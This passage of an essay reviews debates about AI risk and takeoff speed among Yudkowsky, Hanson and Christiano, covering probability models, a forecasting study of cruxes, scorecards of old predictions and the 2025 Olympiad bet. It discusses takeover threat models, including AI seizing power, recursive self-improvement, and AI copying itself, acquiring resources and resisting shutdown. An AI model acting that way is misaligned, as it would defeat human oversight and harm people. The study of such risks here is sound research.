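The MTAIR team wanted to turn Cottier and Shah's informal drawing into a model that could calculate probabilities. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the work, Cottier was a member, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year. The team reviewed the literature, drafted each part of the model, and asked outside researchers for criticism. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarizes the team's work.

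The team built the model in Analytica, a program for drawing and running decision models. Some nodes stand for a hypothesis or an uncertain quantity, and others are modules that contain a smaller diagram. An arrow from A to B means that learning about A should change the probability of B, whether or not A causes B. The arrows can't form a loop, so an argument about feedback, such as Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, has to fit inside a node.

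The team's example path starts with the disagreement about whether high-level machine intelligence will act as an agent. The answer affects how plausible it is that such a system would try to modify itself or design a successor. Whether it could succeed is a separate debate. Whether it would try and whether it could succeed both help determine how likely a very fast takeoff is, and the speed of takeoff affects the probability of catastrophe. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about the middle of this path, while Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of their time on its first step.

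The table compares the two diagrams with the cruxes of the debates. The matches are approximate because the question in a node is usually more general than the one the participants debated.

| Crux in the debates | Nearest question in the 2019 diagram | Nearest part of MTAIR's overview |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one project could outgrow the world | Is one self-improving system more likely than automated research spread among many? | Takeoff, and a scenario in which one system or coalition gains a decisive advantage |
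| Architecture or content | None, though "Modularity over integration?" is related | None |
| Whether to trust untested abstractions | None | Analogies and general priors, in part |
| What the gap between chimps and humans shows | None | Analogies and general priors |
| Whether an AI that only answers questions could be useful and safe | "Agentive AGI?" and "Incentive for agentive AGI?" | Whether high-level machine intelligence is an agent |
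| Whether growth speeds up before the decisive system arrives | "Discontinuity to AGI?" | Takeoff and discontinuities |
| Whether systems like GPT-3 lack a core of generality | "ML scales to AGI?" | Paths to high-level machine intelligence |
| Whether the decisive research must be in a crowded field | None | None |

Both diagrams handle claims about what AI will be like better than disagreements about how to reason about it, which Hanson, Ngo and Christiano all thought were part of what divided them from Yudkowsky. MTAIR improves on the earlier diagram by putting arguments from human evolution and other analogies in a separate module that feeds into the debates about takeoff and timing. A reader can then trace a disagreement about takeoff back to a disagreement about what counts as evidence.

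The project's second stage was to ask experts for probabilities. The software would then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values and counts how often each outcome occurs. A user who disagreed with an expert could replace that expert's probability and see what changed.

Such a model is difficult to build because it needs so many numbers. If every claim is either true or false, someone has to estimate how likely each claim is under every combination of answers leading into its node. A node with three incoming arrows requires eight probabilities, and one with ten requires 1,024. Simpler rules for combining the answers reduce the work, but they add assumptions that the experts may not share.

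*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a successor to MTAIR that aims to automate the modelling, using MTAIR's handmade model as its benchmark. It is based on Bayesian networks, the standard diagrams in which every node has a table of conditional probabilities. Automation would make it practical to map many more texts, but misreading a text would put an arrow in the wrong place, which is harder to notice than a misquotation. Such models are not yet the usual method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from September 2026, found that work on catastrophic AI risk still typically conveys uncertainty through narrative or a set of scenarios, without explicit probabilities.

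### Two lists from 2022

In 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He had complained that people mistook his answers to Ngo for his main argument, and in this list he chose the points himself. Christiano answered with his own list, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", which he described as not exhaustive and written in "the same rambling style".

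Christiano began with the points he agreed with. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, and that this is much more likely than humans killing themselves with destructive physical technologies. He thinks catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon, and doubts there will be a strong consensus about the danger until such systems pose a meaningful risk every year. Even if everyone agreed about the danger, he thinks governments and others might well react in ways that achieve nothing.

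These agreements are the most useful part of the list for anyone who knows Christiano only as Yudkowsky's opponent. A crux map would omit most of them because it includes only points of disagreement. The 2021 logs are also skewed toward disagreement, since people in a debate seldom spend much time on what they both believe. One commenter found it very helpful to see how much the two agreed on the big picture.

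Another commenter questioned how much the disagreements mattered. Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to bet on near-term events, so that Christiano could change his mind if Yudkowsky's predictions came true. The commenter guessed that Christiano would keep working on the same things even if he changed his mind. A claim can be a crux for someone's beliefs without being a crux for their actions, and a list or diagram won't separate the two unless its maker asks about both.

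In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions on the arguments in Yudkowsky's list, with a table for each section. They wanted to work out which arguments worried them most and what this meant for their research. They were speaking for themselves, not for DeepMind. They objected on principle to Yudkowsky's framing of the problem around a pivotal act. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) later grouped the post with the team's other writing about how AI might go wrong.

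The tables have a row for each argument, with the answers in each row sorted from agreement to disagreement. This makes it easy to see how much support an argument had, but it also means that a column does not represent one person. Suppose four of the eight people accept one argument and four accept another. They could be the same four people, in which case the two arguments probably belong together, or there could be no overlap. The totals would be identical. To find a crux, one has to know which answers came from the same person, and the tables don't show that. They also don't show whether Shah, who worked at DeepMind, was one of the eight.

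The two lists also don't show which points depend on which, as arrows in a diagram would. If someone refutes one of Yudkowsky's numbered points, a reader can't tell from the numbering whether the rest of his case depends on it. Shah had asked him much the same question about his argument in the Ngo debate.

### Testing whether a crux is real

Both the debaters and the person drawing the map can be wrong about what would change a debater's mind. One test is to ask people on both sides how probable they think the main claim is, and then how probable it would be if the proposed crux were true. If someone gives the same answer to both questions, the proposed crux is not a crux for that person, however often it comes up in the debate.

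Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues did this with 22 people in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which their employer, the Forecasting Research Institute, published in 2024. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven participants were "skeptics", nine of whom were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven, who were "concerned" about AI, were safety researchers or generalists who knew the field.

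The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on a private forum and held video calls that paired a skeptic with a concerned participant. On each call, both people had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes. Participants and researchers together came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and prepared four for forecasts of about an hour. All but one concerned events by 2030.

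The participants hardly converged. The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the public and political response to AI that spring. In a final survey, each group listed much the same best arguments for the other side as that side listed for itself, so simple misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap. The researchers allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

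One of their two measures, *value of information*, is how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to another. They express it as a percentage of what the person would learn from an oracle who knew whether the catastrophe would happen, and it is low even for good questions. In one of the report's examples, Alice gives a catastrophe a 20% chance. She would raise that to 28% if AI showed certain dangerous abilities by 2030, which she thinks is 35% likely, and lower it to 15.7% if it did not. The question has only about 2% of the oracle's value, but it would still have been among the better ones for the concerned group.

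The second measure, *value of discrimination*, is how much two people expect their disagreement to shrink when they learn the answer. If they give the catastrophe probabilities p and q, the size of their disagreement is

(p − q) × [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))]

with logarithms to base 10. This adds up what each person's forecast would gain, under a standard scoring rule, by switching to the other's view if the other were right. The logarithms give weight to small probabilities, because the researchers thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

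The question that did most to narrow the disagreement between the groups was whether ARC Evals (now METR), a project that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers work through the figures for a typical pair, under the aliases Blake (a skeptic) and Yael (concerned). The last column below comes from applying the formula to their forecasts.

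| | Blake's forecast of catastrophe | Yael's forecast | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The researchers combine these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.17%. The expected disagreement is 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is about 5% (5.35% before rounding) below the starting value of 0.493.

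The report also says that the gap should shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, but it gets the second figure by simply taking 5.35% off the first. Weighting the two gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of one point. The two results differ only slightly, but readers are likely to quote the 5%, which is a reduction on the logarithmic scale.

The expected gap also depends on whose odds one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, it is still 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average, and Blake's barely moves whatever happens. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points. The whole reduction comes from their disagreement about whether testers will find the abilities. If two people gave an event the same chance, they could not expect it to narrow the gap between them in percentage points at all. Christiano and Yudkowsky had spent hours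 looking for a near-term event to which they gave different odds, and without one they had no reason to expect the next few years to settle much between them.

If the testers found the abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael would grow, because Yael would become much more worried. The two would converge only if the testers found no such abilities and Yael relaxed. A positive finding would reassure some other concerned participants, because it would mean that people were testing AI well enough to catch the problem. The question was still the best of those due by 2030 for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting its short and long versions together.

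### What the numbers suggest about the two debates

Most of the disagreement about AI risk did not depend on anything the participants expected to see by 2030. This was partly because the skeptics could consistently expect only small changes in their estimates. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later raising that estimate above 1%.

The study also separates two meanings of "crux" that people in these debates tend to mix. In the ordinary sense, a crux is something that would change a person's forecast a lot if it happened. In the other sense, it must also be likely enough that the person expects to learn much from waiting to see. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed by 2030 on a solution in principle, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to 2%. But they gave this only a 5%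 chance, so it was a crux for them only in the ordinary sense. The median skeptic also gave it a 5% chance, and would not change their forecast if it happened.

Economic growth, which Christiano had used as his test of takeoff, would do little to bring the two groups together. Whether American growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to the median person in either group. The participants disagreed strongly about whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%. The concerned group would learn more about the risk from the answer than from that of any question due by 2030. To the median concerned participant it was worth about 9% as much as the oracle, while the median skeptic would learn almost nothing from it. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth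 would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. In expectation, learning the answer would leave the two groups further apart.

A question closer to foom narrowed the gap more. The question was whether, by 2030, the computing power needed for the best performance on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both groups tended to treat such a drop as a sign that AI was improving itself, and nearly all participants thought it would be bad news.

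Among the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named researchers would say their estimate of the risk had halved. Four of the five, Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah, had taken part in the MIRI conversations. The answer would also move the two groups furthest apart. In the report's example pair, one person would move from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and to 33.8% if they didn't, while the other would stay at one in a billion. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not have changed their forecasts, so this group might not have cared if the MIRI participants had settled their differences in 2021.

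The researchers traced part of the remaining gap to more general habits of thought. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and doubted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and often started from the observation that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of many less intelligent species. Hanson had demanded tested abstractions in 2008, and Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for advance predictions in 2021. The study therefore gives some support to the crux missing from the 2019 diagram.

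The two groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The median skeptic gave 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450. A diagram that covered only whether AI would eventually cause a disaster would show the two groups close together and leave out this difference in timing.

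With eleven people in each group, much of the ranking could be chance. When the researchers drew new samples from the same participants, the concerned group's best questions stayed near the top, but the order of most of the skeptics' questions was mainly noise. The rankings also depend on who took part, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved the concerned experts. Readers can recalculate the rankings from the study's code and data, which are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository. The data list each person's forecasts under an alias, so readers can follow one person from question to question, which they can't do with DeepMind's tables.

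A question can also fail because of its wording. Both groups thought it mattered whether AIs with different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. But when the researchers asked whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this by 2030, the answer had no informational value for the median person in either group. One participant thought this would not be very difficult to demonstrate, and another said the result depended entirely on who was judging. The ARC Evals question covered similar ground with a more demanding test and was the best shared crux. A low score may therefore mean only that nobody has found the right question yet.

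The researchers asked about one event at a time, so they could not tell how people would respond to several at once. Cottier and Shah's arrows are about such combinations. For instance, someone might not be alarmed to learn only that AI will be agentic, or only that its failures will be hard to notice, but might be alarmed to learn both. Testing that link would mean asking each person for four forecasts, one for each combination of the two answers.

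## How have readers scored the debates against later events?

Some readers have scored the old debates against what has happened since. They have to write a summary first, because neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky left a list of dated predictions with probabilities. They pick claims out of several hundred pages, word each one so that events could prove it wrong, and decide which man was for it and which against. Much of the disagreement about the scores is about these choices.

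### 1a3orn's scorecard

The most thorough attempt is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published in 2023. 1a3orn used only the e-book of the debate, to avoid picking each man's best or worst remarks from years of writing, and kept only claims on which the following fifteen years had produced strong evidence. Requiring strong evidence excluded the main question, because no AI had yet reached the point at which Yudkowsky expected it to race ahead of everyone else. 1a3orn also skimmed the passages on the morality of taking over the world, a dispute that Sotala had left out of his summary.

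For each claim, 1a3orn asked whether later events would have been more surprising to someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky.

| Claim, worded so that Yudkowsky agrees | Main evidence | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, is not a promising route to AI | Modern systems far surpass it and do not use it | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before emulations of human brains | AI has advanced, and emulations look as distant as in 2008 | Yudkowsky, by a little |
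| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Developers reuse trained networks for new tasks | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project will not help others much | A better transformer would help with speech, text and images | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Progress after 2012 depended on far more computing | Hanson |
| With the right architecture, human content is unimportant | AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but language models train on human writing | Unclear |
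| Simple architectures will generalise widely | GPT-3 did | Yudkowsky probably never predicted it |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson did slightly better, and could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

The result depends partly on how one divides the claims. 1a3orn notes that the claim about improvements mirrors the one about exchanging what AIs have learned. Hanson got both right because he expected AI builders to converge on common designs. He wins three of the five claims that 1a3orn found easy to call, but if these two count as one, he and Yudkowsky are tied. However, 1a3orn weighed the claims rather than counting them, and thought the claim about computing power was more important than the one about Cyc.

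Hanson's praise of Cyc is hard to score because the belief behind it can be read in two ways. He accepted the view of Cyc's creator that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He was wrong if that means they need facts typed in by hand, so he lost a point on Cyc. But he may have earned part of a point on human content if it means they need humanity's accumulated knowledge. GPT-4's makers trained it on a large share of everything people have written, and the paper on Google's PaLM 2 credits 18 people with work on data, more than it credits with work on the architecture. One commenter thought 1a3orn had misread Hanson, arguing that his praise of Cyc implied that every skill needs its own engineering and that deep learning should not have worked. Another would have given him the full point on human content.

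Yudkowsky took an extreme position on computing power, roughly estimating that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996. Against this, 1a3orn cites the image-recognition system AlexNet, whose makers could train a much larger network because they wrote their code for graphics chips. One commenter thought that sending modern research papers back to 2008 would have done more than sending back modern chips. Another pointed out that training a language model takes enormous computing power but running a small one takes only a laptop. Someone who still sided with Hanson replied that a 2023 laptop running a subhuman model that no longer learns does not vindicate a claim about a human-level mind on a 2008 desktop.

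1a3orn took the scores as support for Hanson's rule that people should rely on abstractions that have predicted successfully before. Hanson had based his forecasts about common designs and sharing on ordinary economics, while Yudkowsky had based his forecast about computing on his own reading of human evolution. A few related claims from one debate are weak evidence for a general rule, though Hanson's worst miss, on Cyc, also fits it because he relied on an AI researcher's opinion rather than economics.

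1a3orn had written that Hanson put the chance of AI doom below 1%. After a commenter recalled that Hanson had put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at about 30%, 1a3orn added to the post that the two men seemed to mean different things by "doom".

### One prediction, two readings

Two careful readers can score the same words differently, as with the claim about AIs exchanging what they have learned. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that AIs with different designs would find it very hard to trade learned content. Even two AIs with the same design might form different concepts of an apple when each first saw one, and their thoughts would then be "effectively written in a different language". He allowed that AIs built on one architecture by the same programmers might manage the exchange with a fair amount of work. Hanson answered that new technologies begin in a wide variety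 of styles and then converge, after which sharing becomes easy. If AIs can share, a leading project's gains spread to its rivals, and a local foom is less likely.

1a3orn calls Hanson the clear winner. Nearly everyone now uses neural networks, and most use the transformer. Developers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another. People have even combined two image generators by averaging their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned. This means taking the mean of each pair of corresponding weights.

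One commenter was very surprised by this verdict, having expected the point to go to Yudkowsky. Another agreed, because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and discard the old ones. Averaging two networks works only if numbers in the same place do the same job. If unit A detects edges and unit B detects colours in one network, but they are the other way round in an equally good network, averaging the two gives units that each do both jobs badly. Networks that share a starting point and early training tend to keep the jobs in the same places, so people can merge differently tuned copies of one model. A commenter cited papers that did this with language models. Another replied that most large language models do not share a starting point, so the method could not pass knowledge between them.

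Each reading is right about part of the claim. Hanson predicted that designs would converge, and they did. Yudkowsky predicted that minds that had learned separately would have trouble exchanging thoughts, and in 2023 rival companies' models could hardly do so. But foom depends on whether a leader's advantage spreads to rivals, which can happen without anyone merging weights. Hobbyists were already training Meta's LLaMA models on GPT-4's output, and any laboratory can copy a published improvement. On that question the verdict for Hanson seems right, although the averaging example does little to support it.

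A later reviewer of the post was less patient with both men. The reviewer wrote that a prediction "might have been astrology the whole time" if people still argue about how it turned out after the time for it has passed.

### Yudkowsky's own score

Yudkowsky had reached the opposite verdict before 1a3orn wrote. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he claimed that he "came off better than Robin Hanson" when the foom debate is compared with later history.

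One of Yudkowsky's main pieces of evidence was AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. He said it played better because it was trained without centuries of human Go knowledge, as one would expect if architecture matters more than content. Hanson thought this was very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could make quick progress without much content. 1a3orn adds that DeepMind's later system for StarCraft II, a game with hidden information and more complicated rules, did need human data to get started.

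The other was GPT-3. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had argued in 2008 that humans design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", while Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many domains. 1a3orn searched the e-book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. In the nearest passage, Yudkowsky says that an AI able to replace a human in biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. He predicts there that human-level AI will be broad, but not that a simple design will be enough to make it so. 1a3orn admits that the general tone of the debate favors Yudkowsky here, but the prediction Yudkowsky remembered was more specific than the one in the book.

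After searching 700 pages for clear predictions, 1a3orn advised readers to ignore anyone who claims a great track record without naming the predictions. A critic of Yudkowsky had set a similar standard in 2022, and one reader complained that the critic applied it unevenly, refusing to count Yudkowsky's loosely worded successes while promoting an equally loose list of his failures.

### Garfinkel's list of failures

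In 2022, after Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel listed six examples of Yudkowsky's overconfidence, but he called them cherry-picked and thought there was about a 50% chance he would have to correct something.

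Garfinkel's third example is the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky had imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power builds an AI that then improves itself. Garfinkel found four main reasons for this forecast in the debate: the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, the brain does not look very complicated beside an operating system, a small change separates chimps from humans, and natural selection produced the human mind although it is a simple process. He thought these reasons were much too weak to support such an extreme forecast. He also thought that Hanson's emphasis on computing and content had fitted the following decade better, though Hanson had not foreseen deep learning either.

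Garfinkel's wording of Yudkowsky's forecast changes. He first writes that Yudkowsky suggested output could "at least plausibly" rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, once the AI had nanotechnology. The figure came from Hanson, and Yudkowsky had said it didn't sound right, but the nanotechnology condition at least keeps the claim close to what he accepted. A few paragraphs later, Garfinkel drops the condition and says Yudkowsky predicted that a small program was "likely" to raise output abruptly by more than a dozen orders of magnitude.

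One reader replied that the forecast still looked about right, since many alignment researchers continued to expect sudden and local progress. The reader added that Christiano, too, thought Hanson's predictions had turned out particularly badly. The reader later edited the reply to withdraw this claim as too strong. Christiano had disagreed with Hanson on some points, but he thought Hanson had done better than Yudkowsky on how sudden and how competitive progress would be, which is the question Christiano is best known for.

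Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would make a narrower claim, that great confidence in a fast takeoff was unreasonable in the 2000s because the arguments for it had gaps that nobody had yet filled. This is easier to defend, but later events can't settle it, since a forecast that was unjustified when made can still come true.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found something to bet on after disagreeing in November 2021 about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six very hard problems for school pupils. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold under the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano also put the chance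 of an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, below 4%.

The two men bet "epistemic credit" rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one bit, the base-2 logarithm of 16/8, because he had thought the event twice as likely as Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would get log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first suggested that readers double the weight they gave Yudkowsky if he won, but then withdrew this because neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

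In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander told readers that Yudkowsky thought a win "a little bit more likely" than Christiano did, and that if it happened they should "update a little towards Eliezer, I guess". Yudkowsky's estimate was twice Christiano's, which is more than a little, but the advice is reasonable. Alexander also admitted that he hadn't worked out how the bet related to the rest of the debate.

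For the deadline, Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI that existed before that summer's Olympiad. On the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano explained how he would judge the 2025 attempts. He would accept proofs in ordinary or formal language, give no partial credit, and allow 4.5 hours for each day's problems. A company could grade its own answers if the result looked defensible, but it could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.

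In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level results. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that each company's language model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Official graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. The prediction market was to resolve in Yudkowsky's favor if either man acknowledged a success. A commenter under Christiano's post later reported that it had done so, "with Paul confirming", which won Yudkowsky his bit. But neither model solved the sixth problem, so the harder feat that Christiano had thought even less likely did not happen that year.

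Readers drew very different conclusions from the IMO result. Under *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, one commenter said the headline result "was obviously going to happen", while another noted that the market was at about 40% shortly before the announcement. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. On this account, AI won gold partly because of which problems came up. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that extra time, hints or a choice among many attempts can turn a weak performance into a gold one, and he declined to comment on results whose methods were not disclosed in advance. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* treats the medal as less important than the fact that general-purpose language models won it without tools.

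The kind of system that won gold also counts against Christiano's reasoning. He had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover would get lucky in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough for gold. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, which tend to need a new idea each time. Language models then won gold in a year when it took 35 points. He was wrong about the medal, but the problem the models missed was a hard one in combinatorics, so he was partly right about what they would find difficult.

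### Why the bet says little about takeoff

Before the result, Christiano explained why the bet would test little. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, few people had invested in the field, and it had little economic value. The bet didn't test their main cruxes, which were whether trends hold, whether crowded fields progress smoothly and whether large investment comes before the end. One reader commented that by this stage they had "lost track" of the views behind the disagreement.

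Someone could also agree with Yudkowsky about the Olympiad and with Christiano about takeoff. A commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the bet for different reasons, and thought most people in deep learning would put the probability even higher than 16%. Christiano replied that this made him uneasy, and that he would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual view. Yudkowsky also complained that they had ended up with this question only after he had named several events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of world output and $10 trillion spent on training a single model. Christiano was happy to bet on the doubling but did not expect the $10 trillion model until after the world had faced the danger from AI.

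Even so, Christiano had said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. Since he gave a win an 8% chance, consistency required him to lower that probability only to about 28% if no AI won: (0.30 − 0.08 × 0.50)/0.92 is 0.283. His reason for the increase was that a win would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than gradual scaling does. That reason fits a special-purpose theorem prover, which a company could have built earlier if it had wanted to, better than it fits the general models that won. A reader who now adopts his 50% may be applying it to a different event from the one he meant.

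How the medals were won is more relevant to the crux about crowded fields. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that a small team took an idea few people believed in and achieved a result even fewer thought possible. That sounds like Yudkowsky's account of how inventions happen. But Google got the same score at the same contest with a somewhat different approach, as Christiano would expect when large companies compete toward the same goal.

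### A failed prediction that had not failed

In his 2025 essay "Foom and Doom", the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes judged one of Yudkowsky's predictions more harshly than his source, Christiano, had. Byrnes wrote that Christiano had cited, as a failed prediction, Yudkowsky's expectation that superintelligence would come from a small group rather than a large industry. A reader checked Christiano's 2022 list, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", and found that it uses "incorrectly predicting" only for Yudkowsky's claim that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson. The list describes him as "expressing the view" that real AI would probably come from a small group.

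Byrnes had also quoted Christiano as calling the idea "improbable and crazy", but Christiano's full remark was that a world takeover by a team of nine now seemed "even more improbable and crazy" than it had at the time of the debate. He was saying how likely it looked, not that it had already failed to happen. Byrnes thanked the reader and changed "as a failed prediction" to "as evidence against Eliezer's judgment and expertise", which he was confident Christiano had meant. Without the correction, later scorecards would have listed a prediction that was still open as a miss.

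### The evidence of late 2026

In 2021 the participants named some tests of their own, and a few now have partial answers. Yudkowsky said that more than $50 billion spent on a single AGI project would begin to favor Christiano's view slightly. Fortune reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure ("Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...", November 2026). That is about eighteen times Yudkowsky's figure, but the company has not spent the money yet, and some of it will go on serving customers.

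Christiano had said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%..." (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The plans for 2026 listed in "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." (Fortune, October 2026) add up to as much as $740 billion. Spending has grown very fast, but nothing like tenfold in a year, so Christiano's forecast looks better on this point.

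Evidence about capability is harder to credit to either side. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", METR (November 2026) estimated AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that AI completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. It is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. A gradualist can point out that AIs able to do an hour's work came before AIs able to do a day's, with large effects along the way. Yudkowsky can answer that nobody knows where on this curve an AI becomes able to overpower everyone else. If the doubling continues, the horizon will go from 27 hours to 2,000, about a working year, in roughly 22 months, so even smooth progress can leave people little time to react.

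In "Perplexity and Intelligence" (November 2026), OpenAI reported how well its base models have predicted unseen text from the company's own code. METR used these data in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026) to calculate that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The acceleration weakens a reader's 2021 argument that the GPT models were no surprise because a closely related measure had followed a smooth trend. It weakens Christiano's own view less, because he expected progress to accelerate as AI took over more of the research. Yudkowsky could say that a feedback loop near its threshold would look much like this. The rate alone can't show which of them is right, since a few good ideas from human researchers might also produce such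 a change.

The verdict against Yudkowsky on algorithms also looks less secure than it did in 2023. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But a desktop computer performing 100 billion operations a second would need about 30 million years to perform 10²⁶. Kaplan also still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Yudkowsky was more right about what drives improvement than 1a3orn allowed, but the basement team he described would still have needed a data centre.

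Hanson cared most about whether one project would leave the others behind, and none has. Scott Aaronson's "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) describes how, on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Hanson would expect rivals to reach such results at about the same time. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expected one project to pull away only after its AI had reached a critical point.

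Christiano's doubling test is still unresolved. One commenter calculated that if human-level AI arrived in 2030, Christiano's view implies that world output should double between 2025 and 2028. Growth so far has been nowhere near fast enough for that. The commenter also recalled Christiano saying that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI came within ten years, and invited him to correct this if it was wrong. If the recollection is accurate, then the faster AI improves while the economy grows at its usual pace, the more Christiano himself should expect the kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky predicted.

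## Did these texts change readers' opinions, and which of their terms lasted?

There is very little evidence about whether the debates persuaded anyone. One reader ran a small survey, and one long-running forecast moved at around the time of the debate. Both are evidence about the debate itself, not the summaries of it.

### Harth's survey

Rafael Harth posted a survey in the comments under the first log between Christiano and Yudkowsky. He asked readers to place their views before and after reading the log on a scale from 1 (strongly with Christiano) to 9 (strongly with Yudkowsky). Thirty-five people answered. The mean rose from 5.2 to 6.06 and the median from 5 to 7.

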